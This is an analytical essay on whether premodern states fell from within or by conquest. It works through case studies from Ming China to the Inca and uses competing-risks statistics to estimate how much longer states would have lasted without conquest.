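Lawyers call something a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, and a harm can have many such causes. People with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria can't properly break down an amino acid found in most protein, so it builds up and damages their brains. A strict diet from birth prevents most of the damage. The damage requires both the gene and an ordinary diet, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it is genetic.

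Epidemiologists describe such cases with "causal pies", sets of conditions that together are enough to produce a disease. Removing any one condition from a pie prevents the disease by that route. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of these methods, distinguishes this model from the counterfactual one, which is used to study what would change without a single cause. A historian needs the whole pie to explain why Rome fell, but the counterfactual model is enough for asking how long Rome would have lasted without invaders.

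The but-for test can also fail to identify any cause. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the house would still have burned without the first fire or without the second. Likewise, if a state was about to break up when an invader arrived, neither the invasion nor the internal conflict passes the test, although together they fully account for the state's fall.

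People often rank causes by calling one the trigger and the other the underlying weakness, as Kohler did for premodern states. A trigger comes late and explains the timing, but it can be just as necessary as the weakness. If gas has been leaking into a room for a week, the match explains why the explosion came on Friday, but if someone strikes a match there every day, the leak explains the timing. Heather reasons this way about Rome, which had lived with civil wars and slow communications for centuries, so they can't by themselves explain why the West fell in the fifth century. This is a good reason to think that something new happened, but it doesn't show that a Rome without civil wars would also have fallen. Halsall would add that the civil wars after 394 were unusually destructive.

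### The Ming

In April 1644, Chinese rebels led by Li Zicheng captured Beijing, the capital of the Ming dynasty, which had ruled China since 1368. The Chongzhen Emperor killed himself. The Manchus, whose Qing state lay north-east of the Great Wall, took no part in the capture. The Ming general Wu Sangui, who held the Shanhai Pass at the eastern end of the Wall, then joined them against Li. Together they defeated Li in late May, and the Qing occupied Beijing in early June.

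If the dynasty ended with its last emperor in Beijing, rebels ended it. But the Ming had been at war with the Manchus since 1618. The court kept many of its best troops in the north-east and paid for the war by raising taxes on peasants already suffering from drought and famine. In 1638 government armies had almost destroyed Li's forces when a Manchu invasion forced the court to call its commanders away. Without the Manchus, the Ming might well have put the rebellion down.

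Without the rebels, the Manchus might have gone on raiding. They had broken through the Wall several times since 1629, and once reached the outskirts of Beijing, but they had never kept land south of the Wall. Wu would have had little reason to let them through the pass while a Ming emperor still ruled. The Qing conquest probably required both the rebellion and the Manchu war.

The recorded cause also depends on the date chosen for the fall. Ming princes set up rival courts in the south, and Wu, by then a Qing commander, had the last of their emperors killed in 1662. A data set would record a revolt if it dated the end of the Ming to April 1644, but a conquest if it used 1662.

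### The Sasanian Empire

In 602 a Byzantine officer named Phocas overthrew and killed the emperor Maurice. Maurice had once helped the Persian king Khosrow II regain his throne, and Khosrow used the murder as a reason to attack. His armies took Syria and Egypt, but the war lasted until 628, and by then the emperor Heraclius had led a Byzantine army deep into Mesopotamia.

Persian nobles then deposed Khosrow. His son Kavadh II had him executed, killed his own brothers and made peace, but died within months. Rival factions raised and removed one ruler after another until they accepted Yazdegerd III, who was still a boy, in 632. Arab armies invaded the following year and won decisive battles at al-Qadisiyya in about 636 and at Nahavand in 642. Yazdegerd fled east, where his own subjects killed him in 651.

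The immediate cause of the Persian empire's fall was conquest, more clearly than in Rome's case. The Persians were less able to resist because of a succession crisis, which began with a defeat by a foreign power. The war in which they were defeated had begun after a coup in Byzantium. Because the causes alternate between internal and external, whether the empire fell from within or by conquest depends on how far back the historian traces them.

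Byzantium is a rough comparison for Persia, because the same long war had exhausted both empires and the same Arab armies attacked them. Byzantium lost Syria and Egypt but survived. It may have done better because Heraclius was still on the throne when the attacks began, so it faced the first of them without a succession crisis. But mountains, sea and strong walls also protected Constantinople, while the Persian capital, Ctesiphon, stood on an open plain near the Arabian desert. One comparison can't show how much of the difference came from stable succession and how much from location.

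### A worked example

An invented example shows why better historical evidence would not necessarily settle the argument. Suppose we knew the exact chance that a state would collapse in a given decade:

| | At peace | Under invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound state | 1% | 5% |
| Decayed state | 5% | 40% |

Of 100 decayed states under invasion, 40 collapse. Without the invasion, only 5 would, so removing it would prevent 35 of the 40 collapses, or 87.5%. Repairing the decay instead would also reduce the number to 5, so it too would prevent 87.5%, and the two shares add up to 175%.

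The two shares add up to more than 100 percent because preventing either the invasion or the decay would have prevented many of the same collapses. Of the 40 collapses, five would have happened without the invasion and five without the decay. One state would have collapsed with neither. If neither condition ever saves a state, that state belongs to both groups of five, so the two groups together contain at most nine states. The remaining collapses, at least 31, needed both conditions.

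Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease has several risk factors. A factor's attributable fraction is the share of cases that would disappear without it, and *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that these fractions can add up to more than 100%.

The shares would add up to 100% if the two dangers did not reinforce each other. Decay alone adds 4 percentage points to the 1% baseline, and so does invasion. If a decayed state under invasion had a 9% chance of collapse, each condition would account for 44% of that chance and the baseline for the remaining 11%. Subtracting the rivals' part of the hazard works only if the dangers add in this way. When the chance is 40%, most of it comes from the combination, and removing either condition eliminates that part.

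We can still calculate shares that add up to 100% by removing the conditions one at a time. Removing the invasion first prevents 35 collapses and then repairing the decay prevents another 4, which gives 87.5% to invasion and 10% to decay. In the opposite order, decay gets 87.5% and invasion gets 10%. Averaging the two orders gives each about 49%, with the baseline making up the rest. This average doesn't measure how many states would have survived without an invasion, which is still 35 of the 40.

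A more informative method treats the combination as its own category. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes "causal pie weights", which assign a share to each type of pie and add up to 100%. A simple version for these states would attribute 2.5% of the collapses to neither condition, 10% to decay alone, 10% to invasion alone and 77.5% to the two together, so most collapses would have both an internal and an external cause.

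### One cause per ending

A data set that gives each state's ending a single code has no category for a weakened empire that falls to an invader. Its coders need a rule for such mixed cases, and the rule can determine the result. Suppose there are 100 states in each cell of the table, and in one decade 51 of them collapse, 45 under invasion.

| Method | Collapses due to invasion | Share of all 51 |
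|---|---|---|
| Code an invasion wherever there was one | 45 | 88% |
| Code decay wherever there was any | 5 | 10% |
| Count the collapses that would not have happened without invasion | 39 | 76% |

Two careful teams could therefore agree on every fact of the same history, yet one could attribute 88% of endings to conquest and the other 10%. Data sets that allow several causes per ending, as Seshat does for transfers of power, at least show which cases are mixed.

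Defenders of single codes can reply that the argument about a guardian depends only on what would have happened without the invader, so it doesn't matter that decay was also necessary. This reply works fairly well in the example, where the rule that codes every invasion gives 88%, not far above the correct 76%.

The rule overstates the share because it includes states that would have collapsed anyway. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a similar distinction that the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins drew between excess and etiologic cases. Excess cases would not have occurred without the exposure. Etiologic cases are all those in which the exposure played a part, including some that would have occurred anyway. Data on conquest resemble a count of etiologic cases, but the argument from missing rivals depends on the number of excess cases.

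The gap between the share of collapses the rule attributes to invasion and the share that removing invasions would prevent depends on how likely decayed states are to collapse in peacetime. If that chance were 30% instead of 5%, and the other figures stayed the same, the rule would attribute 59% of all collapses to invasion, but removing the invasions would prevent only 18%. A list of states that ended can't show which chance is closer to the truth, because it leaves out decayed states that survived without being invaded. To estimate the chance, a researcher would need records of states that lasted as well as states that ended, including empires without peer rivals.

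Single codes can also understate what rivals did, because they miss earlier damage. A code of "revolt" for Beijing in 1644 omits the war taxes and the diverted armies, and a code of "coup" for Khosrow's fall omits Heraclius's invasion. Medical statisticians have a similar problem with death certificates, which often name several diseases. The paper *Are contributory causes of death in part 2 of the death certificate mediators of the events leading to death?* estimates the probability that each death followed one of several possible chains of disease. Historians could try something similar for states, but they have far fewer cases and agree much less about how one condition leads to another.

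The answer also depends on the time span. Over one decade, removing the invasion saves 35 of the 40 decayed states that would have collapsed, but they remain decayed. If they stayed decayed and faced a 5% risk of collapse each decade, half would be gone in about 135 years and more than 99% within a thousand. About 37% of sound states at peace, which face a 1% risk each decade, would last the thousand years.

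## How did empires and isolated states without equal rivals end?

No state has ever ruled the whole world, but a few had no equal in the part they knew. In *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, Wilkinson (1999) defines a system as a self-contained network of states that fight and negotiate with one another, and a universal empire as a state that governs an entire system. He also describes two weaker forms of dominance, hegemony and unipolarity. A hegemon oversees subject states that still run their own internal affairs. A unipolar system has only one great power, but the smaller states don't obey it.

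Hardly any empire was strictly universal. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) points out that even Rome, usually the model case, had neighbours it did not control, from the Picts in Scotland to the Parthian Empire. The five states below therefore only approximate a power without rivals.

| State | Enemies it still had | Duration | What ended it | Kind of ending |
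|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Kingdom Egypt | small neighbours | about 500 years, to about 2150 BCE | the provinces split and fought each other | internal breakup |
| Qin China | steppe nomads | 15 years, 221–206 BCE | revolts across the empire | internal breakup |
| Achaemenid Persia | Greek cities, steppe peoples, rebel provinces | about 220 years, 550–330 BCE | Macedon conquered it | attack from the periphery |
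| Tokugawa Japan | none nearby that attacked | 265 years, 1603–1868 | domestic rebels, after Western warships arrived | internal revolt, with outside pressure |
| Inca Empire | forest peoples and the Mapuche of Chile | about 95 years, 1438–1533 | epidemic, succession war and Spanish conquest | outsider from beyond the known world |

These durations run from each state's rise, so they overstate how long it had no equal rival. Persia had Babylon as a neighbour until 539 BCE, and the Incas did not conquer Chimor, their strongest rival on the Peruvian coast, until about 1470.

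### Breakup in Egypt and China

Old Kingdom Egypt was about as isolated as a large early state could be. *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500-700 BC* (2004), a later article in the same series as Wilkinson's, treats north-east Africa as a separate system until about 1500 BC, when it merged with the one in south-west Asia. Egypt's kings sent expeditions to Nubia for gold, to Sinai for turquoise and to Byblos for timber, but kept no standing army. Provincial officials recruited soldiers when the court needed them.

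Müller-Wollermann (2014), in *End of the Old Kingdom*, dates the kingdom's end to about 2150 BCE, or perhaps slightly later. Egypt then fragmented. In Upper Egypt, coalitions of provinces fought each other, and some provinces starved while others had plenty. But nobody questioned that Egypt should have a king, and a ruler from Thebes reunited the country about a century later.

Egyptologists long blamed the Old Kingdom's collapse on the growing independence of the provinces, where officials began to pass their posts to their sons. Before the reign of Pepy II, most overseers of tax collection in Upper Egypt were buried near the court, but from his reign most were buried in the provinces. Pepy also ruled for a long time and probably left many possible heirs. An ancient king list gives him more than 90 years, though the surviving inscriptions support at most about 64. Later, the eighteen kings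 of the 8th Dynasty reigned for no more than about 50 years in total, an average of less than three years each.

Specialists have challenged most of this explanation. The court lived largely off its own estates, so it may not have been as poor as older accounts supposed. One study found no clear shift in the balance of power between the court and the provinces. The short reigns suggest a struggle over the throne, but they may have resulted from the breakdown as much as they caused it.

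Drought is the best-known alternative. Low Nile floods would have reduced harvests and caused famine, but Müller-Wollermann explains that nobody knows for certain whether the droughts came before or after the Old Kingdom ended. Conference abstracts published by Charles University (2025) show that researchers were still re-examining the chronology. The Egyptologist Thomas Schneider told National Geographic (2015) that most of his colleagues no longer think the Old Kingdom ended suddenly. He and others argue that the effects of climate stress varied across Egypt and were not always harmful.

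Karl Jansen-Winkeln argues that foreigners invaded from the north-east at the end of the Old Kingdom, as he believes they did at the end of every Egyptian empire. This is a minority view, but it would move Egypt into another category. He points to the rapid change after the Old Kingdom, the lack of elite documents from the Nile Delta, and the court's move from Memphis to Herakleopolis. However, the court may have moved because the Nile had shifted eastwards and left Memphis less suitable as a residence. Archaeologists found that the Delta town of Mendes had been destroyed and its inhabitants killed, but they date this to the end of the 6th Dynasty, before the Old Kingdom ended. On present evidence, internal breakup is the more likely cause, and drought may have contributed.

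Qin China broke up much faster. Qin had lived among rival states for more than five centuries before it conquered the last of them in 221 BCE, and it then lasted only fifteen years. *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run* (Dincecco and Wang, 2018) describes how the new empire abolished feudal titles, appointed officials to govern the localities, and standardised writing, money, weights and the length of cart axles.

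The First Emperor died in 210 BCE. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, two courtiers hid his death, forged an order for his eldest son to kill himself, and put a younger son on the throne. The next year, conscripts delayed by rain on their way to a garrison rebelled, supposedly because the penalty for lateness was death. The next dynasty's propaganda may have influenced both stories. In another early manuscript, the emperor chooses the younger son himself. Qin laws from a tomb excavated in 1975 set a fine for lateness to labour service, although soldiers may have faced harsher rules.

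The revolt spread quickly, and by the end of 208 BCE rebels had revived all six kingdoms that Qin had conquered. At court, the young emperor's former tutor had the chief minister executed and then forced the emperor to kill himself. The last Qin ruler surrendered to a rebel army in 206 BCE.

The Xiongnu, nomads on the northern frontier, did not bring the empire down, although Qin had stationed a large army against them. But the revival of the six kingdoms makes it harder to call the fall purely internal. Many of the rebels had grown up in independent states, so one could also see their revolt as a delayed counter-attack by rivals whom Qin had defeated but not eliminated. A state may therefore still face its equals for a generation after conquering them all.

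### Persia and its former client

Macedon was a Persian dependency for part of the reigns of Darius I and Xerxes, and it regained its independence after Xerxes' invasion of Greece failed in 479 BCE. In 360 BCE it was still a weak kingdom that its neighbours regularly defeated. Philip II then reformed its army and took control of most of Greece. His son Alexander crossed into Asia in 334 BCE and beat the main Persian armies at Issus and Gaugamela. In 330 BCE Persian nobles murdered the fleeing king, Darius III.

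Kaufman and colleagues describe a general process that fits this case well. An expanding empire puts pressure on peoples who were previously outside the system, which gives them a reason to copy its methods and form states that can oppose it. If this is common, an empire that conquers all its existing rivals helps to create new ones along its borders.

We have to judge whether a state had an equal by its rivals' strength before the war. If Macedon's victory were enough to make it Persia's equal, then no state that fell to conquest ever lacked an equal, and the claim that states without equals were safe from conquest would be true by definition. In 334 BCE Persia had far more land, people and money than Macedon, and a generation earlier few observers would have named Macedon as the main danger.

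Historians disagree about how healthy the Persian Empire was when Alexander attacked. Greek writers portrayed it as decadent, and it did have serious problems. Egypt had broken away for about sixty years before Persia retook it in the 340s. Two kings died within about two years, shortly before the invasion. Greek sources claim the courtier Bagoas poisoned them both, though a Babylonian tablet suggests the older one died naturally. Pierre Briant, a leading historian of the empire, argues that its government was still working well in 334 BCE. Alexander kept much of that government, including some of the Persian governors, which is easier to explain if Briant is right. If so, the empire fell mainly because it lost battles to an unusually good army.

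### Outsiders in Japan and Peru

The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, kept Japan almost free of war for more than two centuries after putting down a large rebellion in 1638. No nearby foreign power attacked them, and they limited foreign contact to a few channels, such as Dutch and Chinese trade at Nagasaki. Their potential enemies at home were about 260 lords who governed their own domains and kept their own soldiers, so the shoguns made these lords spend much of their time in the capital and leave their families there as hostages.

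Matthew Perry arrived with American warships in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate gave way because it could not match the American guns, and in 1858 it signed trade treaties without the emperor's consent. Opponents accused it of failing in its basic duty to defend the country. Two large domains in the south-west, Satsuma and Choshu, bought modern weapons through foreign merchants, formed an alliance, and overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name in 1868.

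Both domains had been on the losing side when the Tokugawa won control of Japan in 1600. The shoguns let them keep their lands and armies, and both domains still existed 268 years later. No foreign army conquered Japan, and the Japanese state survived, so the shogunate's fall was a regime breakdown rather than a state death.

How much the ships mattered is open to dispute. The shogunate was already short of money, famine had caused unrest in the 1830s, and many samurai were in debt. But it had survived earlier famines and fiscal crises, and its opponents had not united against it before 1853. The ships probably determined when it fell, and may have done more, since they also gave the rebels access to better weapons. The Japanese already knew of the West, having traded with Europeans since the 1540s and expelled most of them in the 1630s.

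The Spaniards who reached the Inca Empire fit that description much better. The emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, and so did the son he had probably chosen to succeed him. Two other sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, then fought a civil war. Atahualpa had just won it when Francisco Pizarro arrived with 168 men in November 1532, captured him at Cajamarca and later executed him. Peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, joined the Spaniards in large numbers. An Inca remnant held out in the forests of Vilcabamba until 1572.

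Many historians think smallpox killed Huayna Capac after spreading south from the Spanish colonies faster than the Spaniards did. Others doubt it because the colonial chronicles describe his illness in different ways. If it was smallpox, outsiders set off the succession war before any of them had met an Inca ruler. Someone counting causes might classify the epidemic and the civil war as internal, although neither would have happened in the same way if the Spaniards had stayed in Europe.

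The civil war made Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire easier and faster, but it is hard to be confident that a united empire would have stayed independent for long. The Spaniards had already conquered the Aztecs, who were not in a succession war when Hernán Cortés landed, though he too had tens of thousands of local allies. If Pizarro had failed, Spain could have sent more expeditions.

### How often one power dominated a region

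Many international relations theorists would expect cases like these to be rare. They argue that when one state threatens to dominate, the others form alliances against it or copy its methods, so no single power stays on top for long. Most of the evidence for this theory came from modern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues tested it on older and non-European systems, including ancient Assyria, India, China and the pre-Columbian Americas, and found that single states repeatedly came to dominate. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and likewise concluded that a balance among several powers is not the norm.

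One reason is that every threatened state would rather its neighbours bore the burden of resistance. An ambitious power can exploit this by bribing some opponents, threatening others, and conquering them one at a time. States may also misjudge which power is the real danger, and by opposing an established power they can clear the way for a new one.

Wilkinson's study gives a rough idea of frequency and duration for one region. He classified the distribution of power in East Asia at 116 dates, 25 years apart, from 1025 BC to AD 1850:

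| Distribution of power | Dates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universal empire | 12 | 10% |
| Hegemony | 11 | 9% |
| Unipolarity | 34 | 29% |
| Two or more great powers, or none | 59 | 51% |

A single power led the region about half the time but rarely controlled all of it. Universal empires never appear at more than three dates in a row, which suggests each period of complete dominance lasted less than a century. Looser dominance could last longer. The Zhou were the leading power at every date from 1025 to 775 BC, and the Manchu Qing dynasty at every date from 1650 to 1850.

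These figures depend on Wilkinson's judgement, and his entries are 25 years apart, so they can miss major changes. The Qin empire, for example, began and ended between his entries for 225 and 200 BC. A state can also change classification without dying. Wilkinson classes the Qing as a universal empire in 1700, as only the strongest power in 1725, and as a universal empire again in 1800.

The Yuan, the Mongol dynasty in China, did lose everything soon after a period of near-complete dominance. Wilkinson classifies it as a universal empire in 1300, 1325 and 1350, though some Mongol groups and parts of South-East Asia remained outside its control. By his account, the throne changed hands nine times between 1307 and 1333, often through coups. Popular rebellions broke out from 1351, and Yuan commanders became regional warlords who fought each other. One rebel group founded the Ming dynasty and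 drove the Mongols out of northern China in 1368–69, with no foreign power of similar strength involved.

Wilkinson also lists the world's isolated systems, counting only those with at least one city of 10,000 people. The Egyptian and Mesopotamian systems merged to form what he calls the Central system. The Central system eventually absorbed fourteen of the fifteen others, including the Andean and Japanese ones. The fifteenth, along the Mississippi, collapsed before 1700, perhaps because of epidemics that travelled ahead of European explorers.

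That result sounds worse for isolated states than it is. The world now has a single political system, so every isolated system must have ended somehow, and many had contained several competing states. Still, their rulers could defeat every enemy they knew of without knowing that stronger ones existed elsewhere.

### War inside a unified China

If having no equal rivals made a state safe, unified China should have been more peaceful than divided Europe. Dincecco and Wang compared the two between 1000 and 1799, when Europe averaged nearly 85 sovereign states and China 1.5. They used lists of major conflicts fought on land, which they consider broadly comparable.

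| | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of states | nearly 85 | 1.5 |
| Major land conflicts | 856 | 1,468 |
| Mostly between states or internal | vast majority between states | more than 65% internal |
| Main foreign attackers | rival states on several sides | steppe nomads, in more than 80% of external conflicts |

At least 950 of China's 1,468 recorded major conflicts were internal, which is more than all the conflicts recorded in Europe. Rebellions led by regional elites against the emperor made up more than a fifth of the total, and mass revolts made up about another 30%. Dincecco and Wang also cite an estimate that early modern China was fighting other states in 56% of years, slightly more often than England or France.

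In Broadstreet's *Why War Didn’t Make the Chinese State*, Wang attributes the high share of internal conflict to China's early and lasting unification. Wang's article with Dincecco suggests two possible reasons. The court struggled to monitor officials in distant provinces, and people across a huge territory had the same government to rebel against, which made large revolts more likely.

Some of the contrast comes from labels. A war between England and France counts as external because they were separate states, but if one emperor had ruled both, the same war would count as a rebellion. In a state that covered the whole world, every war would be a civil war. The Scholar's Stage's *Why Didn’t China Give Birth to Democracy?* praises the data but argues more broadly that categories from Western history sometimes fit China badly. Labels can't explain why China's total was higher, but it may be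 because different researchers compiled the two lists.

The share of conflicts that were internal also doesn't measure how often dynasties ended internally, because most Chinese rebellions failed. The Song dynasty lost northern China to one frontier people, the Jurchen, in 1127 and the rest to another, the Mongols, in 1279. Chinese rebels overthrew the Yuan, and the Ming fell to rebels and Manchus together. Outsiders therefore played a large part in ending two of these three dynasties, though they accounted for only about a third of the conflicts in this period.

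Unified rule in China proved more durable than any dynasty. Between AD 1 and 1800, a single authority governed China for more than a thousand years in total, and new rulers repeatedly rebuilt the empire after it broke up. This could be some comfort to someone who cares more about the order than about who runs it, though the periods between dynasties were often extremely violent.

### What five cases can support

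The five states in the first table lasted 219 years on average, somewhat less than the 300 years used earlier as a baseline for large premodern states. Five states are too few to show that having no equals shortened their lives. If states like these face a constant risk of ending each year, the data are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 110 to 670 years.

The average also depends on which cases are chosen. Replacing the Qin with its successor, the Han dynasty, which lasted about 400 years with one interruption, would raise the average to 296 years. Famous collapses attract historians, so a list of well-known endings probably contains too many dramatic failures. None of the five was global, and outsiders conquered two of them, so we can't infer from them how long a state would last if nobody could attack it.

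They do count against the simple expectation that states without equal rivals would last far longer. If equal rivals had caused nine tenths of the baseline hazard, a state without them would last about 3,000 years on average, and the chance that five such states would all end within about 500 years would be roughly one in 12,000. The exact figure means little because the cases were hand-picked. But to defend the expectation, someone would have to name states without equals that lasted for thousands of years, or argue that frontier peoples and distant outsiders were as dangerous as equals. The Persian and Inca cases give some support to the second argument, but if it is right, having no equals was poor protection.

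Japan is the best candidate for a long-lived state of this kind. It has existed since at least the seventh century, and the sea helped it defeat the Mongol invasions of 1274 and 1281. No foreign power controlled it until the Allied occupation began in 1945. Its governments were much less durable. Domestic opponents overthrew all three shogunates, which ruled from about 1192 to 1333, 1338 to 1573 and 1603 to 1868, an average of 214 years each.

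## How much longer would states have lasted without conquest?

Large premodern states lasted about 300 years on average, which means a hazard of about 0.33% a year. If we knew how much of that hazard came from conquest, we could subtract it and calculate how long states would have lasted without conquest. Demographers and engineers often do this for diseases and machine faults. They call the subject competing risks, meaning that several causes could end something but we observe only the first one that does.

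*Competing Risks* (Rodríguez, 2001), a set of teaching notes, uses the example of an intrauterine contraceptive device. A woman may stop using it because she becomes pregnant, her body expels it, or she has it removed for medical or personal reasons. If her body expels it in the third month, nobody can find out whether she would have had it removed in the tenth. Similarly, when a neighbour conquers a state in its hundredth year, we never learn when it would have broken up by itself.

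### Hazards and shares of deaths

The cause-specific hazard of conquest is the chance that conquest ends a state in a given year, provided the state has lasted until then:

h₁(t) = P(T = t and the cause is conquest | T ≥ t)

Here t is the state's age. The hazard of all other endings, h₂(t), has the same form, and the two add up to the total hazard. If we treat time as continuous, the chance that a state survives past age t is

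S(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du)

The cumulative incidence of conquest is the chance that a conqueror has ended the state by age t:

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₁(u) du

The chance that a state has been conquered by age t is the sum, over each age u up to t, of the chance that it still exists at u times its hazard of conquest at u. If conquest makes up 60% of a constant 0.33% annual hazard, then the hazard of conquest, h₁, is 0.20% a year and the hazard from other causes, h₂, is 0.13%. After 300 years, conquest has ended 38% of states, other causes have ended 25%, and 37% survive. Eventually, conquest ends 60% of states, the same as its share of the hazard.

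Cumulative incidence depends on the hazards of both conquest and internal collapse, because a state that collapses at age 50 can't be conquered at age 100. If the internal hazard doubled and the hazard of conquest stayed the same, conquest's share of deaths would fall from 60% to 43%.

The share of deaths matches the share of the hazard at every age only if the ratio of h₁ to h₂ stays constant over a state's life. Otherwise the share of deaths is an average of the hazard shares at different ages, weighted by how many states die at each age. Very different patterns can then produce the same 60%:

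| Conquest's share of the hazard, first 200 years | Afterwards | Share of deaths | Chance of lasting 1,000 years without conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 60% | 15% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 26% |
| 30% | 88% | 60% | 46% |

With conquest included, the average life is 300 years in all three rows. If states weaken internally as they age, as Scheffer and colleagues suspect, conquest's share of the hazard should fall with age, and the first row would be closest to the truth. Better records that list the age and cause of every ending could settle this by letting us estimate the hazards of conquest and internal failure at each age.

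### Removing conquest

If the risks of conquest and internal collapse are both constant, and removing conquest leaves the risk of collapse unchanged, the average life of a state rises from 300 years to 300/(1 − p), where p is the share of state deaths caused by conquest. The chance of lasting a thousand years becomes e^(−1000(1 − p)/300).

| Conquest share | Remaining yearly hazard | Average life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
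|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.33% | 300 years | 3.6% |
| 30% | 0.23% | 429 years | 9.7% |
| 60% | 0.13% | 750 years | 26% |
| 90% | 0.03% | 3,000 years | 72% |

The gains grow quickly as conquest's share of the hazard rises. Removing the first 30% of the hazard adds 129 years to the average life, while going from 60% to 90% adds 2,250. An error of a few percentage points therefore matters much more if conquest was the main danger than if it was a minor one. The counts of modern state deaths gave shares of 70% before 1945 and 36% since, but the shares here are illustrative because nobody has a good figure for the premodern states behind the 300-year average.

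If conquest caused 60% of state deaths, a state spared from conquest in any given year could expect to last another 750 years, whatever its age, because the hazard is constant. Giving 60% of states an extra 750 years each adds 450 years to the overall average, raising it from 300 to 750.

### Why curing cancer would add so little

Removing a major cause of death can also lengthen life only slightly. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?*, noted that cancer caused about 350,000 deaths a year in the United States, nearly 18% of the total. Yet at the 1964 death rates for American men, eradicating it would have raised life expectancy by only 2.265 years, or 3%. If a state's risk of ending stayed constant over time, removing 18% of that risk would raise its expected lifespan by 22%.

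The difference comes from ageing, because a person's risk of death rises steeply with age and most people saved from cancer are old enough to die of heart disease fairly soon. Keyfitz named this problem the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber. He thought the benefit of a cure depends on how soon the next cause of death arrives, so he rejected the extreme claim that curing cancer would only give people the opportunity to die of something else. Ending tuberculosis and deaths in childbirth lengthened life more noticeably, since the people saved were younger.

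He measured the effect with a number, H, which is the percentage rise in life expectancy from a 1% cut in death rates at every age:

H = −∫ S(a) ln S(a) da / ∫ S(a) da

If everyone died at exactly 75, H would be 0. If the number of survivors fell in a straight line, it would be 0.5, and with a constant hazard it would be 1. Keyfitz put it at about 0.2 for American men and 0.15 for women. States are much closer to 1, even if they age somewhat. Suppose a state's hazard doubles over its first two centuries and then levels off, with the average life still at 300 years. Removing 60% of the hazard at every age would then raise the average to about 690 years, compared with 750 if the hazard were constant.

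ITIF's *Eliminating Cancer Deaths Generate 186 Trillion Total Economic Benefits* (2026) summarises work by economists Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson, who calculated that ending cancer deaths by 2030 would avert 30.7 million American deaths over the next 35 years and save 380 million years of life. For people, then, the reprieve is only about 12 years per death averted. The Taeuber paradox is therefore a weak objection to the 750-year figure.

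Two of Keyfitz's other doubts apply to states more directly. He warned that if cancer and heart disease are different ways that ageing cells fail, eliminating one may change little. Conquest and civil war might likewise be two results of the same weakness in a state. He also thought people saved from cancer would probably be more prone to other diseases than the average person of their age. He calculated his 3% by assuming they were no more prone, so he regarded it as an upper limit.

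### Different futures from the same record

Subtracting the risk of conquest while leaving the internal risk unchanged assumes that the two are independent, so that states spared from conquest would have faced the same internal risk as other states of their age. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that we cannot test this assumption using only records of when and why things ended.

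We can think of every state as having two possible end dates, one when a conqueror would end it if it still existed and one when it would collapse from within. We observe only the earlier date and its cause. Tsiatis showed that infinitely many relationships between the two dates fit any such record, always including one in which the causes are independent. A perfect fit from a model that assumes independence is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent.

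He illustrated the possible error with an invented pair of linked risks. The chance of escaping the first until age a and the second until age b is

P(Y₁ > a, Y₂ > b) = e^(−0.1a − 0.2b − δab)

where δ measures how closely the risks are linked. If someone removed the second risk, 37% would survive to age 10, whatever the value of δ. But if δ is 0.02, an analyst with perfect data who assumed independence would calculate 14%.

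The errors could be equally large in the 60% example, where three different assumptions about which states were conquered fit the same historical record. If conquerors chose their victims without regard to internal strength, states without conquest would last 750 years on average. If they took only states that were about to collapse anyway, the average would stay at about 300 years. If they took only states that would otherwise never have ended, 61% of all states would last a thousand years, and most of those would last forever.

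Something can still be said without assuming independence. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, give a simple example. If heart disease has killed 15% of people by age 60 and cancer has killed 10%, then in a world where only cancer could kill them, between 75% and 90% would reach 60. The lower figure assumes that everyone who died of heart disease would have died of cancer by then, and the higher figure assumes that none of them would. The statistician A. V. Peterson derived these bounds in 1976. For states, they are

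S(t) ≤ chance of lasting to age t without conquest ≤ 1 − F₂(t)

where F₂(t) is the cumulative incidence of endings other than conquest. At a thousand years, the range is very wide:

| Conquest share | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 60% | 3.6% | 26% | 61% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 72% | 90% |

Even if we knew for certain that conquest caused 90% of deaths, the record alone would leave open that removing it gained almost nothing.

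Extra assumptions narrow the range. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1995) studies machines with two kinds of failure and a constant failure rate. If the rate would still be constant after one kind disappeared, independence between the two kinds gives the longest life that the data allow. In the 60% example, the average would then lie between 300 and 750 years. A new state hasn't yet escaped any conquest, so its internal hazard must start at 0.13% a year or more, and a constant hazard can never fall below its starting level.

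Bedford and Meilijson warned engineers that assuming independence can therefore make a component look far too reliable. They added that only a poor engineer would schedule maintenance without considering when a part was likely to fail. A competent conqueror likewise has reason to attack when the target is weak.

*Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves* (Slud and Rubinstein, 1983) expresses the missing information as a ratio, ρ. For states, ρ is the internal hazard of those that conquerors would already have taken, divided by the internal hazard of those they would not yet have taken. If ρ is 1, the result is the same as assuming independence, and if ρ is zero or infinite, the result is one of Peterson's bounds. If ρ is constant over time, the average life in the 60% example is 300 + 450/ρ years.

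| Internal hazard of the spared states, compared with the others | Average life without conquest | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1,200 years | 39% |
| Equal | 750 years | 26% |
| Double | 525 years | 14% |
| Five times | 390 years | 6% |

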